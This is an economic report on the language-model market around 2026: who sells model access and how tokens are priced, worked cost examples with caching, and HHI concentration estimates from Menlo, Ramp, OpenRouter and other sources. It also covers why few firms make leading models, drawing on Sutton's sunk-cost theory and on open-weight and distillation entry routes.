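# Concentration and Choice in the Language-Model Market

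## Who sells access to language models and how it is priced

A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that reads a passage and writes a continuation one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. These models power chat apps such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding assistants, and many of the tools that companies use to handle documents. The leading models need specialized computers, so most people and firms buy access to a model that runs in someone else's data center. They pay either a flat subscription or a charge per token. Software sends requests to the model and receives its answers over the internet through an interface called an API.

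Three kinds of company sell access to language models. Model makers train the models: Anthropic makes Claude, and OpenAI makes the GPT series. Hosts run finished models on computers they own or rent and sell access to them. Together AI, for example, hosts mostly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Gateways, the best known of which is OpenRouter, give buyers access to many models and hosts through a single API. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks the market through 2025 using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. It counts 43 makers and 27 hosts at the start of that year and 85 makers and 90 hosts near its end. OpenRouter's own count of hosts, in its *State of AI 2026* (2026), then rose from 78 to 131 by November 2026.

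Many companies fill more than one of these roles. Anthropic makes and hosts its own models. Google trains the Gemini models, sells both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through Google Cloud, designs its own chips and owns shares in Anthropic. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents computers to it, resells its models and competes with it.

### One request, from program to chip

Suppose a developer has written a coding agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly as it works through a task. The agent sends its requests to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, through OpenRouter.

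The gateway OpenRouter charges developers a fee when they buy credits in advance. Its *Pricing* sets this fee at 5.5% under the Standard plan and 8% under the Business plan. Each request then uses up credits at the host's own price, with no markup. Developers who already have an account with a host can connect it instead. The host then bills them directly, and OpenRouter takes 5% of the list price on use above $25,000 a month.

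The host keeps the model loaded on its machines, runs the request and collects the token price. For Claude, the host may be Anthropic itself or one of three big clouds (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure), which rent out computing power and also sell models. A firm that already pays Amazon every month may prefer to skip the gateway and buy Claude through Amazon's marketplace. Amazon then sends the invoice and keeps a commission. According to a Reuters analysis of Anthropic's draft prospectus, relayed in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), Amazon's and Google's platforms handled 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the two companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar that passed through them. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the marketplaces' share at 48% in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

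Anthropic owns very few of the computers it uses and rents the rest. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports capital spending of only $482 million in the first half of 2026, when the company took in $16.3 billion. In the second quarter, its computing bill was $5.6 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. Much of that bill was not for answering customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving tokens cost $2.4 billion over the whole half-year, and the company spent far more on computing to develop future models.

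The developer pays per token and can stop at any time, but Anthropic reserved its capacity years ahead and owes minimum payments regardless of usage: about $44.9 billion to Microsoft through May 2033, $114.5 billion to Google through July 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through April 2036. These figures come from the prospectus, as reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A further deal with SpaceXAI, for capacity built on Nvidia chips, could reach $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027.

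The last payment goes to the makers of chips and other equipment. According to Tully, this equipment accounts for around 80% of the cost of a data center. The cloud company normally pays for it and recovers the cost through rent. Anthropic has begun to pay for some of it directly, by leasing equipment from Broadcom and, in some cases, buying the chips for data centers that other companies operate. Because rival model makers often depend on the same few clouds and chip designers, an outage at one of these suppliers can affect several model makers at once.

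### Why a closed model has few hosts and an open one has many

Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model, meaning that Anthropic keeps the parameters private and nobody can run it without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic licenses it to the big cloud providers because they bring customers, but keeps some control over the price. On the versions of the service that Anthropic's *Pricing* describes as Anthropic-operated, customers who buy through Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplace pay Anthropic's ordinary rates, less any discount they have negotiated. Google and Amazon also run their own Claude services and publish their own price lists for them. Still, no host can offer the model without permission and undercut the others, and Demirer and colleagues observe that closed models tend to have higher and steadier prices as a result.

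Anyone with the computers can host an open-weight model, and under the most permissive licenses the host owes the maker nothing. Demirer and colleagues found some models with more than 20 hosts. Competition among hosts had not produced a single price for the same model by the winter of 2024–25, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit, compared list prices. Its *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that the cheapest host of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, charged $0.20 per million tokens, the median host about $0.70 and the most expensive $2.90. For the larger 405B version, prices ranged from $0.90 to $9.50.

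MIRI suggests several possible reasons why hosts charge different prices for the same model. Hosts differ in speed and reliability. Some run a compressed copy of the model, which is cheaper to run and may be slightly worse. A firm that already buys everything from one cloud may not shop around for a better rate on tokens. List prices also don't show how much each host sells at those prices, so the most expensive hosts may have had few customers.

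Across nine open-weight models, the lowest price on offer rose almost in a straight line with the size of the model, at about $0.03 per million tokens plus $0.02 for every ten billion parameters. This is what one would expect if competition pushes the cheapest hosts' prices down to their running costs, although MIRI warns that some hosts may have been selling at a loss to win customers. By the same measure, MIRI guessed that OpenAI had sold the original GPT-4, a closed model, at between one and ten times its running cost. The estimate is very loose, but it is consistent with the idea that a developer without rival hosts can charge more than its running cost.

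### What the meter counts

Hosts quote prices per million tokens, and they charge different rates for different kinds of token.

Input tokens are the instructions, documents and earlier conversation that the buyer sends, which the model can process together in one pass. Output tokens are the text the model writes, and it has to produce them one after another, which takes more machine time. An output token costs exactly five times as much as an input token for every Claude model on Anthropic's price list as of 1 December 2026, and for every model on the list of flagship models that OpenAI published in late November.

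Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Makers generally charge for these reasoning tokens as output, and eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) reports this for Claude Opus 5. A buyer who asks for more thorough reasoning therefore pays the same rate for more tokens, and two models with identical price lists can cost very different amounts to use.

For agents, cached input is the most important kind of input. An agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so most of each request is text that the host has already processed. The host can store the processed text and charge much less to re-read it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input rate to store text for five minutes and twice the rate for an hour. Re-reading it costs a tenth of the input rate on most models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable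 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model. The five-minute option saves money after one re-read. On Opus 5.5, storing a text and re-reading it once costs 1.30 times the input rate, compared with 2.00 times for sending it twice without the cache. The one-hour option saves money after two re-reads.

OpenRouter found that its customers, buying from hundreds of models, paid on average nearly 8 times as much for an uncached input token as for a cached one, and 28 times as much for an output token as for a cached input token. At Opus 5.5's list prices, uncached input costs 20 times as much as cached input, and output costs 100 times as much.

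### A worked bill

The cost of a request is a sum with one term for each kind of token:

bill = (fresh input × input rate + cache writes × write rate + cache reads × read rate + output × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

The version of the pricing formula that OpenAI publishes for its business customers has three terms because it leaves out cache writes. It counts reasoning tokens as output.

In October 2026 the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person. Input made up 99% of agents' tokens, which gives 85,338 input tokens and 862 output tokens per request. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens for fresh input, $5 for a five-minute cache write, $0.20 for a cache read and $20 for output. The share of input read from the cache varies by agent, so the table gives the bill under three assumptions about that share. In the cases that use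 the cache, the agent also stores its new input there for the next step.

| Part of the bill | No caching | 90% of input from cache | 99% of input from cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $0.3414 | – | – |
| Cache writes | – | $0.0427 | $0.0043 |
| Cache reads | – | $0.0154 | $0.0169 |
| Output | $0.0172 | $0.0172 | $0.0172 |
| Total | $0.3586 | $0.0753 | $0.0384 |

Caching cuts the price of the same request from 36 cents to between 4 and 8 cents. OpenRouter's 5.5% fee adds less than half a cent in the two cached cases. Agents on OpenRouter averaged 112 turns per conversation in October. At one such request per turn, a conversation would cost about $40 without caching and $8.40 with 90% of the input cached.

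Alderson, in *Watch out for cache read costs*, argues from experience with coding agents that cache reads are becoming the main cost of running them. The table only partly supports this. Alderson assumes that practically all the input comes from the cache, and in the 99% column cache reads are 44% of the bill, level with output. At 90% they are a fifth of the bill, and most of the money goes on storing new text. The discount on cache reads has also grown since the time when they were priced at a tenth of the input rate.

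Most agents run on models cheaper than Opus 5.5. OpenAI charges half as much for GPT-6.1 Sol at each of the four rates, so using it would halve every figure in the table. Across all models on OpenRouter, the average price per million tokens in the week of 9 November was $0.12 for agents and $0.41 for people. At the agents' average, an 86,200-token request costs about one cent.

### Three kinds of buyer

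Chat apps mostly charge subscribers a monthly fee for a usage allowance rather than a price per token, so another question costs nothing extra until the allowance runs out. The economist Alex Smolin explains why in *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics. A seller cannot tell in advance which subscribers will ask for recipes and which will write software all day, but it can offer several allowances and let people choose. In March 2026 Anthropic's individual plans ran from $20 to $200 a month and differed mainly in how much use they allowed, while OpenAI kept its most advanced reasoning for its $200 plan. Some sellers make no models of their own. Poe, which is owned by the question-and-answer site Quora, sells a monthly budget of points that subscribers can spend on many companies' models.

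Firms buying for their staff have traditionally paid by the seat, with a license for each employee. Anthropic sells Team and Enterprise plans this way, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise. But OpenAI also has Enterprise agreements that charge by the token. Under these, messages that employees send to GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT cost the firm $2 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Administrators can set budgets and limits for each user.

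Developers buy tokens through an API and build the model into their own programs. Smolin notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge them a flat rate per token with no subscription, and interprets this as a choice to win customers now and take profits later. Those are the published prices, but large customers negotiate. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving them into multi-year contracts that offer cheaper tokens in return for a fixed minimum spend. Smolin's theory predicts this scheme, among others, for a seller seeking profit. About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. Most of that revenue carries no long-term commitment, and many of the contracts let a customer cut back or leave with little or no notice.

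## How concentrated the market is, and why the measures disagree

Buyers can choose among dozens of model makers and more than a hundred hosts, but there may still be very little competition if two companies receive nearly all the money. Economists therefore weigh sellers by size, usually with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all sellers' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many small sellers scores close to 0.

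The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20% of a market, which score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In this example, that number is 3.8 rather than 4 because the shares are slightly uneven.

Squaring market shares gives large sellers most of the weight. One firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, while fifty firms with 1% each add 50 in total. This helps with language models, because published figures usually cover the top two or three makers and group everyone else together.

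### The thresholds in US merger law

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both review mergers in the United States, and both use the HHI. Under Guideline 1 of their current rules, the 2023 Merger Guidelines, a market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated. The agencies consider a market from 1,000 to 1,800 points moderately concentrated. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so a market of equal firms is highly concentrated if it has five or fewer.

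A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If a firm with 20% of the market buys one with 5%, the HHI goes up by 2 × 20 × 5 = 200. The agencies presume a merger is illegal, unless the companies rebut the presumption, if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. The 30% threshold goes back to a 1963 Supreme Court decision.

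The agencies first set the threshold at 1,800 in 1982, raised it in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. Under the second Trump administration, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson announced that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect, arguing that constant rewriting damages the agencies' credibility. Global Legal Post's guide to US merger control describes this as a joint decision with the Justice Department.

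These rules apply to mergers. A company that wins half the market by attracting customers does not break them, so for language models the 1,800 line is only a point of comparison.

### How companies divide their API spending

The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures publishes yearly estimates of how companies divide their spending on model APIs. The latest, from its enterprise AI report *2026* (2026), published on 3 November, are 55% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google. A year earlier, they were 40%, 27% and 21%.

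| Maker | 2025 share | Squared | 2026 share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 | 55% | 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 | 31% | 961 |
| Google | 21% | 441 | 9% | 81 |
| Everyone else | 12% | 0 to 144 | 5% | 0 to 25 |
| HHI | | 2,770 to 2,914 | | 4,067 to 4,092 |
| Effective number of suppliers | | 3.4 to 3.6 | | 2.4 to 2.5 |

The lower figure for "everyone else" assumes very many tiny sellers, and the higher one assumes a single firm. The choice hardly changes the 2026 index. By this measure, companies were buying from the equivalent of about three and a half equal-sized suppliers in 2025 and fewer than two and a half in 2026. Anthropic's share alone accounts for about three-quarters of the 2026 index and would put the index well above 1,800 however the others divided the rest.

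If Anthropic bought a maker with 1% of the market, the HHI would rise by 2 × 55 × 1 = 110 points, which at this level of concentration is enough for the agencies to presume that the deal was illegal. But they would first have to persuade a court that enterprise API spending is a market in the legal sense. Menlo chose that category for a report, and a court might define the market more widely or more narrowly.

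### Checking the spending figures

Menlo invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. When Anthropic went public in November, Menlo's website congratulated the company "from your partners." Menlo has an interest in showing Anthropic far ahead, so the market shares in its report need checking against other data.

Company revenue is the most direct check. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI says more than half of it came from enterprises. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. If that share held in the second quarter, Anthropic's enterprise revenue was about $9.3 billion, up to 1.9 times OpenAI's in the third quarter. This is close to the ratio of 1.8 between the two companies' shares in Menlo Ventures'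 figures.

The match is partly luck. The figures come from different quarters, and Anthropic's revenue in the second was about two and a half times its revenue in the first, so a comparison within one quarter would probably put it further ahead. OpenAI's enterprise revenue also includes ChatGPT licenses, which are not API spending. But some of Anthropic's usage revenue comes from its own coding agent, which Menlo counts as an application. None of this suggests that Menlo has greatly exaggerated Anthropic's lead. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, from around May 2026, also fits a market with two dominant sellers, though it covers only startups and so excludes Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

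Menlo's market shares look more reliable than its spending total, which is harder to confirm. Menlo estimates that companies were spending $177 billion a year on using AI by September 2026, and that 69% of this, or about $122 billion, went to the leading labs. Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter sales and Anthropic's second-quarter sales by four gives a combined total of about $86 billion a year, including sales to consumers. Anthropic's growth over the summer and other labs' sales could explain the difference.

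Ramp processes corporate card and invoice payments for tens of thousands of American businesses and counts how many of them pay each AI supplier. By this count, Anthropic was barely ahead in October 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), reports that 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic that month, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models.

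These percentages are not market shares, because one business can pay several suppliers. The rates for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both companies. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian put this overlap at 16% in February 2026 and 8% a year earlier. An HHI requires shares of a single total, so squaring Ramp's percentages would produce a meaningless number.

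A customer count also gives a firm with one subscription the same weight as a firm with a thousand engineers running agents. According to Kharazian, the median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200, about 600 times as much. That top 1% provides 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses on Ramp, and is mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If the heaviest spenders favor Anthropic, Menlo's 55% to 31% and Ramp's 44.8% to 40.6% can both be right.

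Ramp's spending figures allow a rough test of this. Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, reports that in November business spending rose 5.5% at Anthropic, fell 6.2% at OpenAI and rose 0.6% across all model suppliers. The overall rate is an average of the suppliers' growth rates, weighted by size. If the smaller suppliers grew at the overall rate, Anthropic must have had about 58% of the two leaders' combined spending, compared with 64% in Menlo's figures. The estimate is sensitive to this assumption. If smaller suppliers held a tenth of the spending and grew by 10% in the month, OpenAI and Anthropic would have been about level.

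Two other sources cover large companies more directly. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, tracks thousands of enterprises that send requests through its gateway. It publishes each maker's token share and its "wallet share", calculated by multiplying tokens by the supplier's published price. Because this ignores negotiated discounts, wallet share will overstate the money going to whichever supplier discounts most. Databricks charts wallet shares for closed and open-weight models separately, so they can't be combined into a single HHI. In the closed-model chart, Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own group, while Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok share one labeled "other". That grouping fits Menlo's picture of two leaders and a distant third, although it is weak evidence by itself.

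A different supplier leads in a survey by the technology site VentureBeat. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that in August 162 enterprises named the main platform on which they coordinate AI agents. OpenAI got 33% of the answers, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%. The survey counts each company once, whatever it spends, and a company can coordinate its agents on one maker's platform while buying most of its tokens from another. The respondents volunteered, and the leading platform changed as the sample changed between earlier waves, from Microsoft in spring to Anthropic in June and back to Microsoft in July. These results are too unstable to overturn the spending data, but they do show that the supplier with the most revenue need not be the one around which companies build their systems.

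### Tokens and dollars on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes both tokens and spending for the same customers, so the effect of the unit is easy to see there. In the week of 23 November 2026, open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens, up from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025. Closed models nevertheless took nearly three-quarters of the money. Taking 74% as the closed models' share of spending, an average closed-model token cost about ten times as much as an open-weight one:

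(74 ÷ 22) ÷ (26 ÷ 78) ≈ 10

The market leader also depends on the measure. It is DeepSeek by tokens on OpenRouter, OpenAI by spending there in September, and Anthropic by Menlo's enterprise figures. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week ending 22 November two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, processed 80.4 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 38%. That share alone adds nearly 1,500 points to a token-based HHI. In spending on OpenRouter, however, American companies have led. Marshall notes that OpenAI passed Anthropic there in the week of 7 September, for the first time since February 2024.

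Much of the difference comes from agents, because most of what they send is cheap cached input. In November, the API keys that OpenRouter classifies as agentic accounted for 79% of all tokens but 54% of spending and 21% of requests. A token count gives a cached token the same weight as a freshly written one, which costs many times more. A model that is popular for long, repetitive agent work can therefore have a large share of tokens but earn little revenue.

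Token shares can also change sharply. *LLM Market Share* (Ermut, 2026) calculates them from OpenRouter's data on tokens bought with its credits, which excludes customers who connect their own accounts. On that measure, the Chinese company Xiaomi went from about 3% in May 2026 to 70% in July, after it cut prices and raised usage limits. Xiaomi's share alone would contribute 4,900 points to July's HHI. When shares change this quickly, one month's HHI would be a poor guide to the next.

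OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. It processed 182 trillion tokens in the week of 9 November. At an average price between the $0.12 per million tokens that agents paid and the $0.41 that people paid, customers spent between $22 million and $75 million that week, while Anthropic's revenue averaged about $890 million a week in the second quarter. The platform was also small in tokens a year earlier. Demirer and colleagues cite a figure of 100 trillion tokens for Microsoft's Azure in the second quarter of 2025 alone, while OpenRouter handled 127 trillion in the whole year to November 2025.

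OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mostly app developers, disproportionately young and startup-oriented. They chose a service whose main attraction is easy access to many models, so they are probably more willing than most to try a cheap new one. According to Ermut, more than half of the usage comes from outside the United States, whereas Ramp covers only American businesses. OpenRouter's figures exclude firms that buy directly from a model maker or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

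The estimates for open-weight models show how much the population matters:

| Source | Customers | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | Developers using its gateway | 78% | A little over 25% |
| Menlo Ventures, autumn 2026 | Enterprises | 19% | 4% |
| Kharazian, November 2026 | American businesses on Ramp | – | 1% |

Ramp's figure excludes companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, because they pay for machines and electricity rather than tokens. Their use does not pass through OpenRouter's gateway either. The true share of open-weight models in all model use is therefore probably higher than Ramp's 1% suggests, but nobody knows how much higher, since none of these sources counts self-hosted use well. All three show that open-weight models take a small share of the money. OpenRouter's 78% describes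 the developers who use OpenRouter, and there is no good reason to apply it to everyone else.

### One market or many

Every figure so far puts all uses of language models into one market. But a company that needs help with programming may gain nothing from a cheap model that translates well. Demirer and colleagues therefore calculated the HHI separately for each kind of use, from the tokens that OpenRouter's customers consumed during 2025. Most uses were highly concentrated. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000, the equivalent of two or three equal firms. Translation scored close to 8,000. If only two makers served translation, that score would mean that one of them had about 89% of the tokens.

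For all uses together, the index was clearly lower. The arithmetic produces this result whenever different makers lead in different uses. Suppose a market has two uses of equal size, and a different company has a monopoly in each. Each use scores 10,000, but the combined market scores only 5,000 because each company has half of it. The combined score would make the market look more competitive than it is for a buyer who needs only one of the uses.

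Concentration is a problem for buyers when they have no alternatives, and token shares by use don't show whether alternatives exist. In the same data, OpenRouter's translators paid only about $0.17 per million input tokens in late 2025 and mostly chose models well below the best available. A leader in translation with 89% of the tokens would have had little room to raise its price, because many other models could have done the job. Demirer and colleagues similarly warn that their categories are not markets in the antitrust sense.

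Within each use, the concentration index was about the same whether the researchers counted by model or by maker. If buyers had spread their tokens over several models from one company, the index would have been much higher by maker than by model. Most of the tokens in each use went to one or two models, and which models those were changed during the year.

These results share the usual bias of OpenRouter data and have other limits. OpenRouter classified a random sample of requests by use, and nearly half of recent tokens were for programming, far more than in the economy as a whole. The figures are also from before the surge of open-weight models in 2026, so the 2025 levels may no longer hold for any particular use.

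### Chat apps

Spending is a poor measure of chat-app use because many users pay nothing. The usual substitute is visits to each app's website. By Ermut's calculation from Similarweb's traffic estimates, ChatGPT's share of these visits fell from 74% in October 2025 to 53% in July 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 14% to 26.5%.

The HHI for chat apps was between 5,672 and 5,816 in October 2025, depending on how the other apps split the remaining 12%, and between 3,511 and 3,931 in July 2026. The effective number of suppliers rose from just over 1.7 to between 2.5 and 2.9. Chat apps are still highly concentrated, but much less so than before, while enterprise API spending became much more concentrated, according to Menlo's figures. Whether "the AI market" is becoming more or less concentrated therefore depends on which of these is meant.

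Labs rank very differently by enterprise API spending than by web visits. Anthropic has over half of enterprise API spending in Menlo's figures, but in August 2026 it had only 9% of web visits, compared with OpenAI's 55%, when visits are grouped by the lab behind each app.

Web visits are an imperfect measure of use. Similarweb estimates them from a sample, and they include websites opened on computers and phones but not the phone apps, which many people use instead. A visit also counts the same whether someone asks for a recipe or works with the model all afternoon. If ChatGPT's users moved to its phone app faster than Gemini's users moved to theirs, ChatGPT's share of visits would fall even if nobody switched chatbots. The decline is large enough that this probably doesn't explain all of it, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

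### Choosing the unit

The right measure depends on the question. Judging whether a maker could raise its prices starts with its share of spending on one kind of use, at the prices customers actually pay. No public source provides this share. Menlo's shares come closest, but they combine all uses.

Even a perfect measure of spending share would miss the competition from models that buyers could choose but mostly don't. Kharazian argues that open-weight models work like low-cost airlines, limiting what the big companies can charge far more than their 1% share would suggest. In this view, American makers kept their customers by offering strong models at low prices. There is some evidence for this. The average price per million tokens that Ramp's business customers paid fell 21% in a single month in the autumn. A drop that large would be surprising if the two incumbents faced little competition,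 but the average would also fall if customers shifted toward cheaper models or cached more of their input.

Spending shares are less useful for judging the effects of a failure. If Anthropic's models went down for a day, the customer count would show how many firms noticed. That would be at least 44.8% of Ramp's businesses if every paying firm was using the models. Token counts would better indicate how much automated work stopped. Spending would mostly reflect the effect on the top 1% and leave out nearly all the disruption to people using free chat apps.

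Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts the company that made a model or the company that sold it. Menlo assigns spending to the maker, but customers often buy Claude through Amazon or Google, whose marketplaces handled about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If the same proportion of Anthropic's API sales went through them, split evenly between the two, and OpenAI sold everything itself, counting by seller would give Anthropic 28.6% of the market, OpenAI 31%, Google 22.2% and Amazon 13.2%. The HHI would drop from about 4,100 to about 2,450, equivalent to roughly four equal suppliers instead of two and a half.

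A firm that wants to know how many vendors it could buy from might prefer the lower concentration figure. The higher figure is more informative about pricing power, because those vendors sell Claude on Anthropic's terms. Buying from both Amazon and Google would do little to protect a firm against a faulty model, because both would be selling the same Claude.

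## Why few companies make leading models, and why the lead keeps changing hands

Training a leading model costs a lot of money before the model earns any, which favors a few large companies. Even so, a new model takes the lead every month or two, and on some gateways cheap models from younger companies now process most of the tokens.

### A large bill before the first sale

A maker pays for a training run once, however many tokens the finished model goes on to sell. Economists call this a fixed cost, F. Each token also costs a little to serve, c, mostly for chips and electricity. If the model sells q tokens in its lifetime, then

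average cost per token = F/q + c

The first term shrinks as sales grow. The numbers below are invented, based on a training cost of $2 billion and a serving cost of $0.50 per million tokens.

| Tokens sold over the model's life | Training cost per million tokens | Serving cost per million tokens | Average cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 trillion | $4.00 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| 2,000 trillion | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
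| 10,000 trillion | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.70 |

The largest of these makers could charge $1.00 and earn $3 billion after paying for training. A newcomer with an equally good model and a twentieth of the sales would lose money at any price below $4.50. Fixed costs appear to be large in practice too. Anthropic's accounts show that in the first half of 2026 it spent far more on computing for future models than on serving tokens.

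In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe competition among the leading makers as fierce, but they expect the market to narrow to fewer firms because of economies of scale and because one model can serve many uses. They worry that the market could tip toward a single company, and that makers could combine with the companies that supply their computers or sell their products.

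### Why a bigger market may not make room for more makers

A fixed cost matters less as a market grows. In a standard textbook model with identical products, the number of firms that can break even is the square root of S/F, where S is total spending by buyers and F is the fixed cost of entry. If entry costs $1 billion and buyers spend $100 billion, ten firms can break even. If buyers spend $400 billion, twenty can.

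The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some industries don't follow this pattern. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back by leaving the market. Technology sets some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. A firm can also choose to spend more on research or advertising to make buyers prefer its product, and this spending can earn more in a bigger market. Rivals have to match it or lose customers. Sutton called these chosen costs endogenous, and tested the idea by comparing food and drink industries across six countries.

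In a simple version of the model, doubling a product's quality multiplies its fixed cost by 2^β, so a higher β means that quality gets expensive faster. The number of firms N that can break even then solves

N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

In this model, the number of firms the market can support does not depend on its size. If doubling quality quadruples a firm's cost (β = 2), there is room for about 2.6 firms. If it multiplies the cost by sixteen (β = 4), there is room for about 3.7. A larger market leads each firm to spend more on quality, which uses up the revenue that would have supported another competitor.

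Nobody has measured β for language models, so the equation can't predict how many makers will survive. But the pattern looks familiar. Menlo Ventures' estimates imply that the effective number of suppliers to companies fell from about 3.5 to under 2.5 in the year to autumn 2026. Over the same period, the makers' spending plans grew far larger. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter.

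Not all of that money is sunk in Sutton's sense, because the commitments stretch over many years and much of the capacity will serve paying customers rather than train models. Anthropic might also be able to transfer some of the capacity to others if demand fell short. But a newcomer that wanted to match Anthropic's scale would still have to make similarly large commitments before it had any customers.

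Sutton's result is weaker when buyers want different things, because being best at one thing doesn't win every customer. Demirer and colleagues found something like this on OpenRouter in late 2025. Google's models led in just over half of the twelve kinds of use the study tracked, other makers led in the rest, and most tokens went to models well below the best available. That leaves room for many makers of cheaper models, even if only a few can afford to compete at the top.

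### Cheaper ways in

A company can avoid much of the cost of training by starting from someone else's model. When a maker releases an open-weight model, any other company can download it, train it further on its own data and sell the result.

Distillation is another shortcut. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions and trains a weaker model to reproduce the answers. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used this method to build Alpaca from a small model that Meta had already paid to build. They spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and less than $100 on training.

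The savings from distillation are limited. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, which at first impressed human raters, but they barely improved on tests of facts, programming and problem-solving. The way to improve them was to start with a better base model, and good base models are expensive. Distillation therefore helps companies that are already strong to catch up, but someone still has to pay to develop the model being copied.

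The leading makers generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. People disagree about whether governments should also step in. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 newsletter, describes an industry letter that defends open-weight models and asks policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful copying.

Makers of open-weight models are not far behind the leaders. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. The record then was 162.5, so Kimi K3 was between four and five months behind at that pace. But the gap is not closing steadily. On Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the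 best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Outside money also lets a company pay for training before it has sales. By July 2026, Thinking Machines, a startup founded in 2025, had a model that scored about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eleven months earlier. But investors fund the leaders too. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) describes a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI, which had revenue of about $20 billion. Money on that scale helped an incumbent stay ahead, and few newcomers could raise as much.

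Competition among hosts lowers the price of using an open-weight model. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the chance that a host changed its price for a model in a given week was 5.5% for open-weight models and 1.8% for closed ones. Weighting models by usage widened the gap to 10.5% against 0.9%. Hosts selling the same closed model charged nearly identical prices, so adding more hosts did little to lower prices.

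This competition makes it hard for an open-weight maker to recover its training costs. In the invented example, a host that downloads the model can break even at $0.50 per million tokens, while the largest maker needs $0.70. The maker has to cover the difference some other way, for instance by offering faster service, keeping its newest model private for a while or relying on investors. Some makers can charge more. In July 2026, customers of the web-hosting company Vercel paid more than eleven times as much per token for Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as for DeepSeek's models.

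### What the cloud companies bought

Much of the outside money came from the big cloud companies. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft has long been a major investor in OpenAI. The model companies spend part of each investment renting computers from the investor.

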